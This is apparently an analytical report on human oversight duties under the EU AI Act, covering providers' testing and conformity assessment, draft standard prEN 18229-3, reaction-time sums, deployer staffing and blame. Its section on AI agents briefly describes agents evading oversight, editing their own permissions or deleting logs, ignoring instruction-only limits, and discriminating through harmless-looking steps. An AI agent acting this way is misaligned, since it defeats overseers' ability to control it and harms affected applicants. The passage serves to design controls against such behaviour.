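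Article 9 supports a more demanding reading. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before marketing them, to ensure that the systems comply with the other requirements, including Article 14. Providers must define the metrics and thresholds for these tests in advance. It is difficult to see how a provider could test whether people can effectively oversee its system without having people try. Because the Act does not specify a measure of effective oversight, the provider has to choose one.

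For example, the software company could give ten recruiters 400 applications each, including 20 from suitable people whom the tool has wrongly ranked low. If the recruiters find 14 of the 20 on average, their detection rate, the share of wrong outputs they catch, is 70%. The Act sets no minimum detection rate, so the company would have to explain why the risk from missing the other six is acceptable. A market surveillance authority could disagree, but it would have a test result to assess rather than only a description of the override button.

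### Who checks that the provider has complied

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of Annex III systems in every area except biometrics assess their own compliance before selling the system, so no outside body will examine the ranking tool. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design and development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

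All these steps can be done in an office from the files, and none expressly requires anyone to watch a recruiter use the tool. How demanding the procedure is depends on the documentation. Internal control means comparing a result with a target if the provider has defined a detection rate and tested for it, but only confirming that screens and buttons exist if the documentation describes nothing else. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems by delegated act, taking into account how well internal control prevents risks and whether enough assessors are available.

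Annex IV, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the technical file to contain an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14, including the technical means that help deployers interpret the output. The provider must also describe its risk management and testing in the file. The annex sets no length or method for the oversight assessment, so a company could write that recruiters can override every score and that this is adequate. The company would make the file more useful by naming the screen or control that addresses each remaining risk, reporting how users performed in tests, and explaining why it rejected stronger measures. An authority that opens the file in 2029 could then check the reasoning against the tool.

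Small and medium-sized companies may provide this information on a simplified form that the Commission is to draw up, and the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps. Article 14 itself still applies to all of them, so a 30-person company's ranking tool needs the same kind of working controls as a large competitor's.

For biometric systems, the provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. There is still no harmonised standard for human oversight, so a provider preparing a face recognition system now should plan for an outside assessment. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority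 does this assessment instead of a notified body.

For AI in products such as medical devices, compliance with Article 14 is assessed as part of the procedure under the product's own law. The Omnibus clarifies that this also applies when the product has an Annex III use. If the procedure involves a notified body, that body examines the oversight measures along with the rest of the product. The Omnibus lets bodies designated under product law assess high-risk AI, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for products start to apply, so a device maker should check whether its usual assessor has applied for designation under the AI Act.

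## Choosing how people will oversee the system

Article 14 lets the provider choose the oversight measures, as long as the measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, sorts them into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The draft is mainly for providers and covers every sector, according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from BSI, the British standards body. DIN, the German standards body, publishes the table of contents for free in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and sells the full text from €105.20.

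The right category for a system depends mostly on how soon an error does harm and whether anyone can undo it.

### Review after the fact

A reviewer who looks at outputs after the system has produced them has time to read the whole file. She can also compare many cases, which is the only way to find some faults. For example, she might see from a month of rejections, but not from a single one, that the ranking tool places women too low. Review also takes little staff time, because she can work from a sample.

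Sampling is a good way to discover that a tool has a fault, but it misses most individual errors and so does little for the people affected. If the tool rejects 380 applicants, eight of them wrongly, and the recruiter rereads 20 rejections picked at random, she has about a 65% chance of seeing none of the eight. If she finds one, the other seven stay rejected unless she reviews the remaining rejections.

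Review also depends on records. CEN-CENELEC's companion draft on record keeping, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has headings on logging events for monitoring after sale and on the people involved in reviewing matches from remote biometric identification.

This kind of oversight suits systems that make many similar decisions with slow or reversible effects. A benefits agency can pay arrears when a review finds that a payment was wrongly reduced, but this doesn't undo the harm to a claimant who has already lost her flat. Providers can also design systems to make decisions easier to reverse. If a system holds rejections for two days, a recruiter who checks the list every evening can correct mistakes before applicants are notified.

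None of the three category headings mentions human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person approves every decision. A two-day hold might count as retrospective review, since the recruiter examines an output that already exists. Only the part on remote biometric identification has a heading on using technical measures to prevent unreviewed outputs, which fits the two-person rule in Article 14.

### Intervention on an alert

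Alerts let one person oversee far more than she could watch continuously. In a waterworks where AI controls the chlorine dose, for example, a sensor downstream sounds an alarm when the concentration leaves a safe range, and the operator can do other work until then. If a failure of the dosing software would endanger people, it is probably a safety component in critical infrastructure and therefore high-risk.

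Alerts work only for errors that someone has foreseen and can measure. A sensor can detect when chlorine is outside its safe range, but no sensor can detect that an applicant would have been good at the job. The ranking tool can raise an alert when it fails to read a CV, but not when it ranks one wrongly with high confidence. The recruiter may then assume that the ranking is sound because there was no alert.

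False alarms are the other problem, especially when errors are rare. A system might make 10,000 assessments, 100 of them wrong. If its alarm catches 90 of the errors but also goes off for 5% of the correct assessments, it will raise 495 false alarms. About 85% of the alerts will then be false, and an overseer who has learned this will be tempted to dismiss them quickly. The provider can make the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more errors.

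Alerts work best for systems with measurable signs of danger and enough time between the alarm and the harm for someone to act. The sensor should also be independent of the AI. If the dosing software raises the alarm itself, a faulty chlorine reading can cause it to give the wrong dose and also fail to raise the alarm.

### Continuous monitoring

A person who watches a system while it runs can notice problems that nobody programmed an alarm for. She also knows what is going on when she needs to act. For example, a surgeon who sees a robotic arm move towards a blood vessel can stop it at once, without having to read a message and find the right screen.

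People tend to lose concentration when they watch a process that almost never goes wrong, so a ten-minute demonstration is poor evidence of how well they will monitor a system in the sixth hour of a shift. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) therefore suggests studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set duration.

Providers may also expect too much of the people overseeing the system. *Human oversight* (2025), a TechDispatch report from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, discusses the assumptions that operators can do the task and have "fitting intentions". A plant operator whose bonus depends on uninterrupted production, for example, has a reason to hesitate before stopping the line.

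Cost limits this kind of oversight too. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people working 35 hours each, not counting holidays and sick leave.

Continuous monitoring is worthwhile where a few machines work at a speed people can follow and a mistake could do serious harm. It hardly suits the ranking tool, which can score 400 applications in less time than the recruiter takes to read one.

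Many systems need a combination of oversight methods. The waterworks could use alarms to catch sudden overdoses and a monthly review to catch a slow upward drift that never reaches the alarm threshold. The ranking tool could hold rejections for the recruiter to review, alert her to unreadable CVs, and give a colleague monthly figures on who gets invited.

### How long the overseer has to react

In the draft standard, a heading on the "reaction timeframe" comes just before the one on selecting measures. This order makes sense because a provider needs to know how soon an error does harm before it can choose between an alarm and an evening review.

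Suppose over-chlorinated water from the waterworks reaches the first homes 30 minutes after the software sets a wrong dose. The sensor takes 5 minutes to raise the alarm. The operator then takes 10 minutes to notice it, 10 to decide what to do and 2 to stop the dosing, which leaves 3 minutes to spare. If a second dosing line goes wrong at the same moment and she can deal with only one line at a time, she won't stop the second line in time.

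| Step | Time needed | First line: minute finished | Second line: minute finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor raises the alarm | 5 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Operator notices | 10 minutes | 15 | 15 |
| Operator decides | 10 minutes | 25 | 37 |
| Operator stops the dosing | 2 minutes | 27 | 39 |

The second line stops nine minutes too late. To save both, the operator would have to make each decision in five and a half minutes.

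On these figures, she will be late for any error that occurs less than nine minutes after the previous one. If errors occur at random, once an hour on average, about one in seven is followed by another within nine minutes. At four an hour, nearly half are. False alarms also take up her time, because she has to rule them out.

It is also safer for a provider to plan for slow responses, such as those on a night shift, than for the average one. If the operator takes 10 minutes on average to notice an alarm, she will sometimes take 14, and the water will reach the homes before she stops the dosing.

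The time an operator takes to notice a problem is often the cheapest to shorten. An alarm on her phone might reach her in two minutes, which would leave 11 minutes to spare for a single error but still be one minute short for two at once. A second operator would close that gap but cost much more. The software could also switch to a fixed, safe dose as soon as the alarm sounds and let the operator decide when to switch back. Preventing harm would then no longer depend on her speed, but only if the fixed dose is safe for as long as she might take.

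Some AI systems have to act faster than a person can intervene. One that disconnects a faulty section of a power grid, for example, may have to act within a fraction of a second. The draft has a heading for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. People can still set the system's limits beforehand and review its actions afterwards, but the provider has to prevent most of the harm through the system's design.

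### The rest of the draft

The draft covers "overload and conflict" after the reaction timeframe and the choice of measures. The operator with two alarms is an example of overload. Conflict could mean two overseers who disagree or one overseer with competing duties. The draft also has a heading on reviewing who has been assigned to oversight.

A separate part deals with measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. Its headings cover the conditions for doing so, the documentation needed, "limitations on residual risk" and notifications. A strict limit on residual risk would restrict how much the retail chain's recruiters have to catch.

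The draft has two headings on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a standard that required testing would give authorities something firmer to inspect. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a provider who buys the text can check the verb to see whether testing is required. Either way, the passage is short. DIN's contents list puts both headings and the next one on the same page, while the rules for remote biometric identification run over about three pages.

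The draft then lists four functions for intervening, which correspond to the controls in Article 14(4). At the waterworks they differ mainly in how far the error has already gone:

- **Disregard:** the software recommends a dose, and the operator does not use it.
- **Override:** she replaces the software's dose with her own.
- **Reverse:** she undoes a dose that has already gone into the water, for example by flushing the pipes.
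- **Safe state transition:** she takes the software out of control, and the pumps continue at a fixed dose.

Nobody can reverse a dose once people have drunk the water. Where reversal is impossible or slow, the other three functions have to work within the reaction time.

The draft ends with documentation and an annex that matches the draft's clauses to the AI Act. The annex is worth reading carefully because it shows providers how far a presumption of conformity could extend.

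### Which standards are ready

The German public enquiry on prEN 18229-3, when outsiders could comment, ran from August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The committee now has to deal with the comments. The final standard seems to have no official publication date.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal on 14 October. The standard changes fairly little for human oversight, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that it "changes everything". It mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have organised procedures for complying with the Act, and it is no substitute for a standard on Article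 14.

The risk management standard, which matters more for oversight, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to public enquiry in May 2026, and the draft on record keeping has also reached that stage. The oversight draft has a part on integration with risk management, so changes to one may require changes to the other. Standards on accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and bias are also still in development.

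*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts after a positive enquiry vote, without a further vote. The human oversight standard now looks set to miss that target. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be ready in June 2027, a little over five months before the rules for hiring tools start to apply. A smooth vote could bring that date forward, while serious disagreement could push it past December 2027.

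Two other documents may help in the meantime, but neither gives a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC's international draft, *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight and was open for comment until February 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* is a planned guide to how the European standards fit together.

A non-governmental organisation has also complained about how these standards are made, arguing that private bodies were writing far-reaching rules without enough transparency and that the Commission was doing too little about it. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies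 for more openness. The complaint has some merit here, because a rejected applicant who wants to know what the draft expects of the recruiter's oversight would have to pay more than €100 to find out.

### Building to a draft

A software company that wants to sell a new hiring tool in December 2027 needs to start designing its controls before June. The draft gives it a structure and covers questions it might otherwise miss, such as what happens when two alerts arrive together. If the final text stays close to the draft, much of this work will also count towards the presumption of conformity.

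Until then the company gets no presumption, and the text may change. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, carried a warning that it was "subject to change without notice". The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that this draft failed to win the required approval in its enquiry, and the standard passed only after a later vote.

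The structure of the oversight standard has already changed twice. In January 2026, human oversight was in Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, together with logging and transparency. In March, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), a project page from Serbia's standards institute, described a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By August, Part 3 covered only human oversight. A company that had organised its files around the January draft would have had to rearrange them each time.

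The company can most safely start by building what Article 14 requires regardless of the final standard, such as a working override and a stop that leaves the system in a safe state. The reaction time calculation is equally safe, because the standard won't change how long it takes for harm to occur. In its technical file, the company should link each measure to an article of the Act and keep the draft's clause numbers in a separate column, so that only that column has to change if the committee renumbers the clauses.

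### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans a task, uses other software to carry it out, and takes many steps with little or no human involvement. Agents range from those that ask for confirmation of every action to those that run alone. The Act does not use the term "AI agent", but Nannini and colleagues show that agents meet every element of its definition of an AI system.

The software company might turn its ranking tool into a recruitment agent that reads applications, searches the web for missing details, ranks the candidates, books interviews and sends rejections. The company could build it as five smaller agents and argue that only the one that ranks candidates is high-risk.

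The Commission's draft guidelines on classification reject this argument, just as they reject splitting a tool into modules. Slaughter and May's *A Look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that agents that coordinate their actions count as one system if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) notes a narrow exception for components that are genuinely separable, perform only procedural or preparatory tasks, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. An agent that books interviews for candidates the recruiter has chosen could qualify, but probably not if it offers the best-ranked candidates the first slots.

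The guidelines cover only classification, not how to oversee an agent once it is classified as high-risk. As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues had found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents. They also cite a prediction by the Future Society, a nonprofit, that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

#### Why approving every step breaks down

Asking the recruiter to approve every step would take her longer than reading all the applications herself. If the agent takes 12 steps for each of 400 applications, she has 4,800 approvals to give. At 15 seconds each, that takes 20 hours, compared with about 13 hours to read the applications.

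She would probably approve faster than that and learn little from each request. The agent asks separately to search for an applicant's name, open a public profile, save a note and update a score. Each step looks harmless, but the profile may have shown that the applicant was pregnant, and the agent may have lowered the score because of it. The recruiter would then have approved every step of an act of discrimination without seeing how the steps were connected.

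Requests also delay the agent, which gives users a reason to switch them off or click through them. The provider has to design for this foreseeable misuse too.

#### Limits and thresholds

It is better to require approval just before an action that affects someone outside the system. The recruitment agent could search its own files and draft messages freely, but would need the recruiter's approval to send a rejection. She would then make at most 400 decisions, and for each one she would see the whole application and a list of the sources the agent used.

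The provider first has to know what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues consider this the basic compliance task and call for a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. The company can then sort the actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need approval, and those it must never take, such as searching applicants' social media.

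The company should enforce these limits by restricting the agent's access, because the model may misread or ignore limits that are only written into its instructions. For example, an agent whose account has no permission to send email cannot email a rejection, even if it decides to. This approach also fits the Act. In Principle explains that recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

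Thresholds are useful for actions that are harmless in small numbers. The agent might be allowed to ask applicants for missing documents but have to pause after 50 messages in an hour. The count has to be cumulative across all connected agents, or five agents could each send 49 messages without triggering a pause. Like any alert, a threshold catches only what it measures, so a limit on the number of messages will not catch a single message that asks an applicant about her health.

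#### Stopping an agent

A stop button is a poor substitute for holding back important actions, because an agent can do a lot of damage in the time a person ordinarily takes to react. An agent that sends a message every two seconds would send 810 in the 27 minutes that the waterworks operator needed.

The stop button also has to stop more than the agent's main program, because the agent may have started other agents, scheduled messages for the next morning or left a task running on another company's server. To stop all of it, the provider can cancel queued actions and revoke the agent's access to email, calendars and files. The recruiter then needs a list of what the agent had finished, because it may already have invited 12 of 20 candidates to interviews that nobody else knows about.

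The agent should not be able to change or disable these controls, since agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, may learn to evade oversight. An agent that can edit its own permissions or delete its own logs is not under effective control, even if the stop button works in a demonstration.

Agents that change during use are even harder to oversee. They may store information from earlier tasks and behave differently in March than they did in January. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace these changes. That is strict, but it is hard to see how a recruiter could "properly understand" an agent's limitations when its provider no longer knows them. The software company could keep the agent on one version, log everything it stores and clear its memory between vacancies. The agent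 would then learn less, but the instructions the recruiter read in January would still be accurate in March.

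## What the deployer must do: appointing, training and empowering overseers

Oversight will fail if the deployer assigns it to someone who has no time for it, even if the provider has built good controls and written clear instructions. Article 26 therefore sets separate duties for deployers. These duties will apply to the retail chain and other deployers of Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, though some older systems are exempt.

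How much competence or support an overseer needs is still open. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, but they set no date for them.

### From the instructions to the logs

The twelve paragraphs in the European Commission's *Article 26* don't follow the order in which an employer would do the work. Before the retail chain switches on the ranking tool, it has to read the instructions for use and take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the providers' duties do not mention organisational measures. These measures matter most for the chain because it decides who reviews applications, how many each person handles and who can overrule whom.

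The chain must also assign the overseers and inform workers' representatives and any affected employees, such as shop staff who apply for a warehouse job through the tool. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. An old job description that still requires a forklift licence would be a poor input. Public authorities, in addition, may not use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU database.

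Once the tool is running, the chain must monitor it as the instructions describe and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. That minimum is short compared with the ten years for which a provider must keep its technical documentation. An authority investigating a year after a round of hiring could therefore find a full description of the override button but no record of whether anyone used it.

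If the chain has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It would have such a reason if a recruiter noticed that the tool ranked nearly every woman below 200th place. If a serious incident has happened, the chain must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants can be one. The chain should decide in advance who can suspend the tool, or the tool may keep rejecting people while the head of human resources is away.

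Deployers probably have to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specified, although Article 26 does not order this directly. Article 13 requires the provider to put those measures in the instructions, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the instructions. The chain would therefore have a weak case for treating a limit of 30 applications an hour in the instructions as only advice, even if it cited the deployer's freedom under Article 26(3) to organise its own resources. That freedom lets the chain choose how to keep to the limit, for example with two full-time recruiters or five part-time ones.

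### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under *Article 27*, some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private companies may provide public services.

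The retail chain doesn't need an assessment for its ranking tool, but a city council that uses the same tool does, and so does the benefits agency.

The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the risks to them, and what the deployer will do if those risks occur. It must also include "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures". The agency could meet this requirement by writing that a caseworker reviews every proposed refusal. The authority would learn much more if the agency wrote that three caseworkers review about 300 proposed refusals a day and named who covers for them when they are ill.

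The agency must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office. It must also update the assessment when its contents go out of date, for example if the agency cuts the three caseworkers to one. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows that the Omnibus lets deployers refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment they may already have made under the GDPR. This saves work, but a paragraph about oversight written for a data protection officer may not mention staffing.

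A company that looks up its duties with an online compliance checker could easily miss Articles 26 and 27. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that only five of the checkers it examined covered Article 26 and only three covered Article 27.

### Competence and training

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't define any of these terms.

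Suppose the chain gives the job of overseeing the tool to a payroll assistant because she has a few spare hours. The tool ranks an applicant 250th because it doesn't recognise his Polish forklift certificate. A warehouse recruiter would see that he has driven forklifts for ten years and check the certificate, but the payroll assistant sees a missing licence and agrees with the tool. She lacks the competence for the job, and an afternoon's course on the software won't give it to her.

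An experienced recruiter may have the opposite problem. She can judge a warehouse CV, but if she doesn't know that the tool ranks people with career breaks too low, she will read their applications no more closely than the rest. Her training has to cover this tool and its known faults, and the chain has to train her again when a new version has different faults. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that people lose the ability to overrule a system precisely when the system is good. That seems right, since a recruiter who finds a mistake once a month gets little practice at overruling the tool.

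### The general AI literacy duty

The duty to train overseers is separate from the general duty on AI literacy in Article 4, which covers all AI systems, high-risk or not, and has applied since February 2025. According to CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and contractors.

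In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council reduced this to a duty to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and specified that nobody has to guarantee a particular level for any individual. According to Recital 8, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The new wording has been in force since 27 July 2026, but *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a compliance framework from October, still gives the old one.

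The Omnibus did not change Article 26(2). Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* treats the training, authority and support of high-risk overseers as a requirement on top of Article 4. Article 4 now requires an effort, while Article 26 requires that the people assigned have the necessary training.

The weaker Article 4 does not necessarily lower the bar for overseers. A company might argue that it does, because ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers* describes their competence partly in terms of AI literacy. But the recital calls for an "adequate level" of literacy, which is close to the standard that legislators removed from Article 4 and kept for overseers. A half-hour video about chatbots might satisfy Article 4, but it would not teach the recruiter about career breaks.

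### Support and the staffing sum

An overseer who knows the job and the tool may still be unable to do much without support. She may see only the top 20 applications because the chain bought a cheaper licence, or have nobody at the software company to ask about a strange score. The most common problem is probably a lack of time.

Suppose the ranking tool makes 1,200 recommendations a day across all the chain's vacancies, and two recruiters review them. If each works 7.5 hours, they have 45 seconds per case. If a proper review takes four minutes, because the recruiter has to read the CV, compare it with the job and check the reasons given for the score, the work takes 80 hours a day. The chain then needs about 11 people, or 14 if meetings and breaks leave each of them only six hours for reviewing.

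If the four-minute estimate is right, forty-five seconds per case can't be enough for every application. Some applications need no longer, though, so the pace doesn't prove that the recruiters are rubber-stamping the tool's output. The chain can check the estimate by timing a few experienced recruiters who have no target to meet.

A chain that can't hire 11 people can change the work instead:

| Arrangement | Hours of review a day | People needed |
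|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 cases at 45 seconds | 15 | 2 |
| All 1,200 cases at 2 minutes | 40 | 6 |
| All 1,200 cases at 4 minutes | 80 | 11 |
| 900 simple cases at 30 seconds, 300 others at 4 minutes | 27.5 | 4 |
| Tool used for only 225 cases, at 4 minutes | 15 | 2 |

Of the options that keep the tool, sorting the cases saves the most. The chain should sort by written rules, such as whether an applicant for a driving job has a driving licence, and not by the tool's scores. If it used the scores, an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranked low would also get the shortest review. A screen that shows the relevant parts of the CV next to the job requirements could also help. If it cuts the average review from four minutes to three, the chain needs eight people for all 1,200 cases.

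The benefits agency could instead let its system grant claims automatically and have caseworkers review only the proposed refusals. With 300 refusals among 1,200 recommendations, the review takes 20 hours and three people can do it. This works less well in hiring, because an applicant whom the tool wrongly invites may take an interview place from a better candidate.

Giving the recruiters more days helps with a sudden rush but not with a steady flow. At four minutes a case, two recruiters finish 225 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 975 each day.

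The chain could also pay an outside firm to do the reviews, but it would remain the deployer and would need a way to check that the contractors read the applications. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a report that several contractors hired to grade answers from OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work. If no arrangement gives reviewers enough time, the chain has to use the tool for fewer vacancies.

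### Authority

An overseer has authority if she can reject the tool's output and the chain then acts on her decision. A lack of authority is sometimes obvious, such as when she can only "flag" a score and a regional manager must approve every change. It is harder to spot when her job description gives her full authority but the chain discourages her from using it.

Targets can discourage a recruiter from overriding the system's recommendations. If confirming a recommendation takes ten seconds but overriding it takes three minutes because she has to fill in a form, 30 overrides take an hour and a half out of her day and make her look slow to her manager. Time pressure has the same effect even without a formal target, since every override delays the remaining cases.

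Mistakes also have unequal consequences for her. If she invites the applicant ranked 250th and he leaves after a week, everyone can see who overruled the tool, but if she follows the tool in rejecting a good applicant, probably nobody will find out. Agreeing is therefore safer for her even when she thinks the tool is wrong. McClune goes further and argues that the law requires someone who can override the tool, while the systems around her penalise that person. McClune's article is an opinion piece with no figures on how common such penalties are, but they can arise without a company intending them.

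The chain can reduce the pressure by requiring the same short note whether a recruiter accepts or changes a score, and by checking a sample of accepted recommendations as strictly as it checks overrides. It should not set a target number of overrides, because recruiters would then have to change sound scores to meet it.

Senior managers also have to accept that an overseer may stop the tool on a busy day and be wrong. The AI Act does not protect her from discipline for doing so, whereas the Platform Work Directive protects staff who oversee platforms' systems. EU whistleblower law covers her if she reports a breach of the Act, but reporting a breach is a much bigger step than changing a score.

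### Who takes the blame

An overseer with little authority may still be held responsible when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, although the automatic system received that information. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full, and they shut off pumps that should have kept running. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly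 on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but objects to considering them separately from the control room's design and the managers' decisions.

More recently, in 2018, a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to MIT Technology Review, the press first blamed Uber but within days turned to the driver's distraction. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

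Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate a pattern, so her examples don't show how often operators take more blame than they deserve. But it could happen to the recruiter. If she confirms the rejection of a strong applicant after 45 seconds, the log contains her name and the time, but probably not the chain's refusal to hire more reviewers.

Naming an overseer with real powers makes an organisation more accountable. If nobody has the job, the human resources department and the software company can each assume that the other is watching the tool. A named recruiter gives applicants someone to contact and the regulator someone to interview. She can also refuse to review cases in 45 seconds each, or at least object in writing. Because Article 26 requires the deployer to provide competence, authority and support, a log full of 45-second reviews is evidence against her employer more than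 against her.

This reply is convincing only if the overseer's powers match her responsibility. If a recruiter can't slow the work down or stop the tool, naming her doesn't tell outsiders who could have prevented the failure. The chain should also record who decided how many reviewers to employ. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* recommends a named business owner and a documented oversight route for each important system. If that owner is the manager who controls the budget, and the recruiter's objections go to him in writing, it will be much harder to blame her alone.

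### Dividing the work by contract

VDE concludes that provider and deployer must cooperate closely when implementing the oversight measures, but the Act doesn't require them to agree on how. Article 25(4), in Osborne Clarke's text, requires a written agreement between a provider and the companies that supply parts of its system, such as the maker of an underlying language model. Neither that requirement nor the voluntary model terms that the AI Office may publish for such agreements cover the provider's customers.

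This allows each side to rely on the other. The software company knows that its tool ranks people with career breaks about ten places too low, but considers the remaining risk acceptable because it expects recruiters to read those applications carefully. The retail chain assumes that a tool with a CE marking makes few such mistakes, and assigns two recruiters to 1,200 cases a day. The software company can show its instruction and the chain can show its letters of appointment, but nobody has worked out that following the instruction takes more hours than the recruiters have.

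*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions that would expose this problem, including whether the measures left to the deployer are feasible, whether the provider has explained how to implement them, and whether the two exchange information as new risks emerge. The chain should ask about feasibility before it signs, and the software company can answer only if it knows how many applications the chain expects.

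A useful contract would state the review time and reviewer skills that the provider assumed in its risk analysis. It would require the provider to announce each new version before it goes live, with updated instructions and time to retrain the recruiters. If the provider hosts the tool, the chain also needs access to the logs, because the Act requires it to keep only those under its own control. In return, the chain could report when recruiters override the tool and why, which would help the provider find faults its own tests missed.

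Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, thinks proof that a company has assigned and trained an overseer is weak evidence that the overseer can overrule the system. Bauer's view that only a contract can settle whether human oversight is real until late 2027 overlooks the GDPR, under which courts already examine whether human review is meaningful. But a contract, unlike the GDPR, can commit a supplier of human review to pay if the review fails.

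The sum has to allow for failures the customer can't prove. If each failure costs the chain €10,000 and it can prove only half of them, the outside review firm would have to promise €20,000 per proven failure to cover the chain's losses on average. Some courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss. English courts may allow one that protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as such an interest.

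Contract terms also bind only the parties. The contract can require the software company to compensate the chain for bad instructions, but it can't transfer the chain's duties under Article 26. If the chain's recruiters lack the time or authority for oversight, the market surveillance authority can fine the chain, even if the contract makes the software company responsible for "all regulatory compliance".

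## How compliance teams turn human oversight into checklist items

A compliance officer must decide what would count as proof of "effective oversight" before she can tick it off. The officer at the software company therefore splits Article 14 into smaller statements that a colleague can confirm with a document, such as "the screen has an override button". The retail chain does the same with Article 26, using items such as "every recruiter has completed the training". How much the finished list shows about the recruiter's work depends on how the items are worded and what evidence the two companies accept.

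### Four published lists

Checklists for Article 14 already exist, although the article doesn't apply yet. The longest of the four discussed here is the toolkit in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, from November 2026. Researchers at three universities in Pisa wrote it with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for companies that build recruitment tools on another company's language model. It has 94 checklist items, broken down into 488 guiding questions. Forty of the questions concern Article 14, and more than 60 concern the logs that Article 12 requires.

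Many of the 40 questions are good. To answer one, the provider must match every risk it has identified with an oversight measure, which would expose a known problem with career breaks that nobody has been told to look for. Another, about a system halted by a malfunction, is "how are previously processed instances handled?" This would probably remind a designer who had forgotten about the queued rejections.

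But the software company could answer all 40 questions without ever watching a recruiter use the tool. None covers how many wrong scores recruiters caught, and none has a pass mark. For the question on interpreting scores, the researchers give the output of explanation techniques as an example of suitable evidence. That output shows that the tool can produce an explanation, but not that a recruiter understood it. The researchers leave an empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work.

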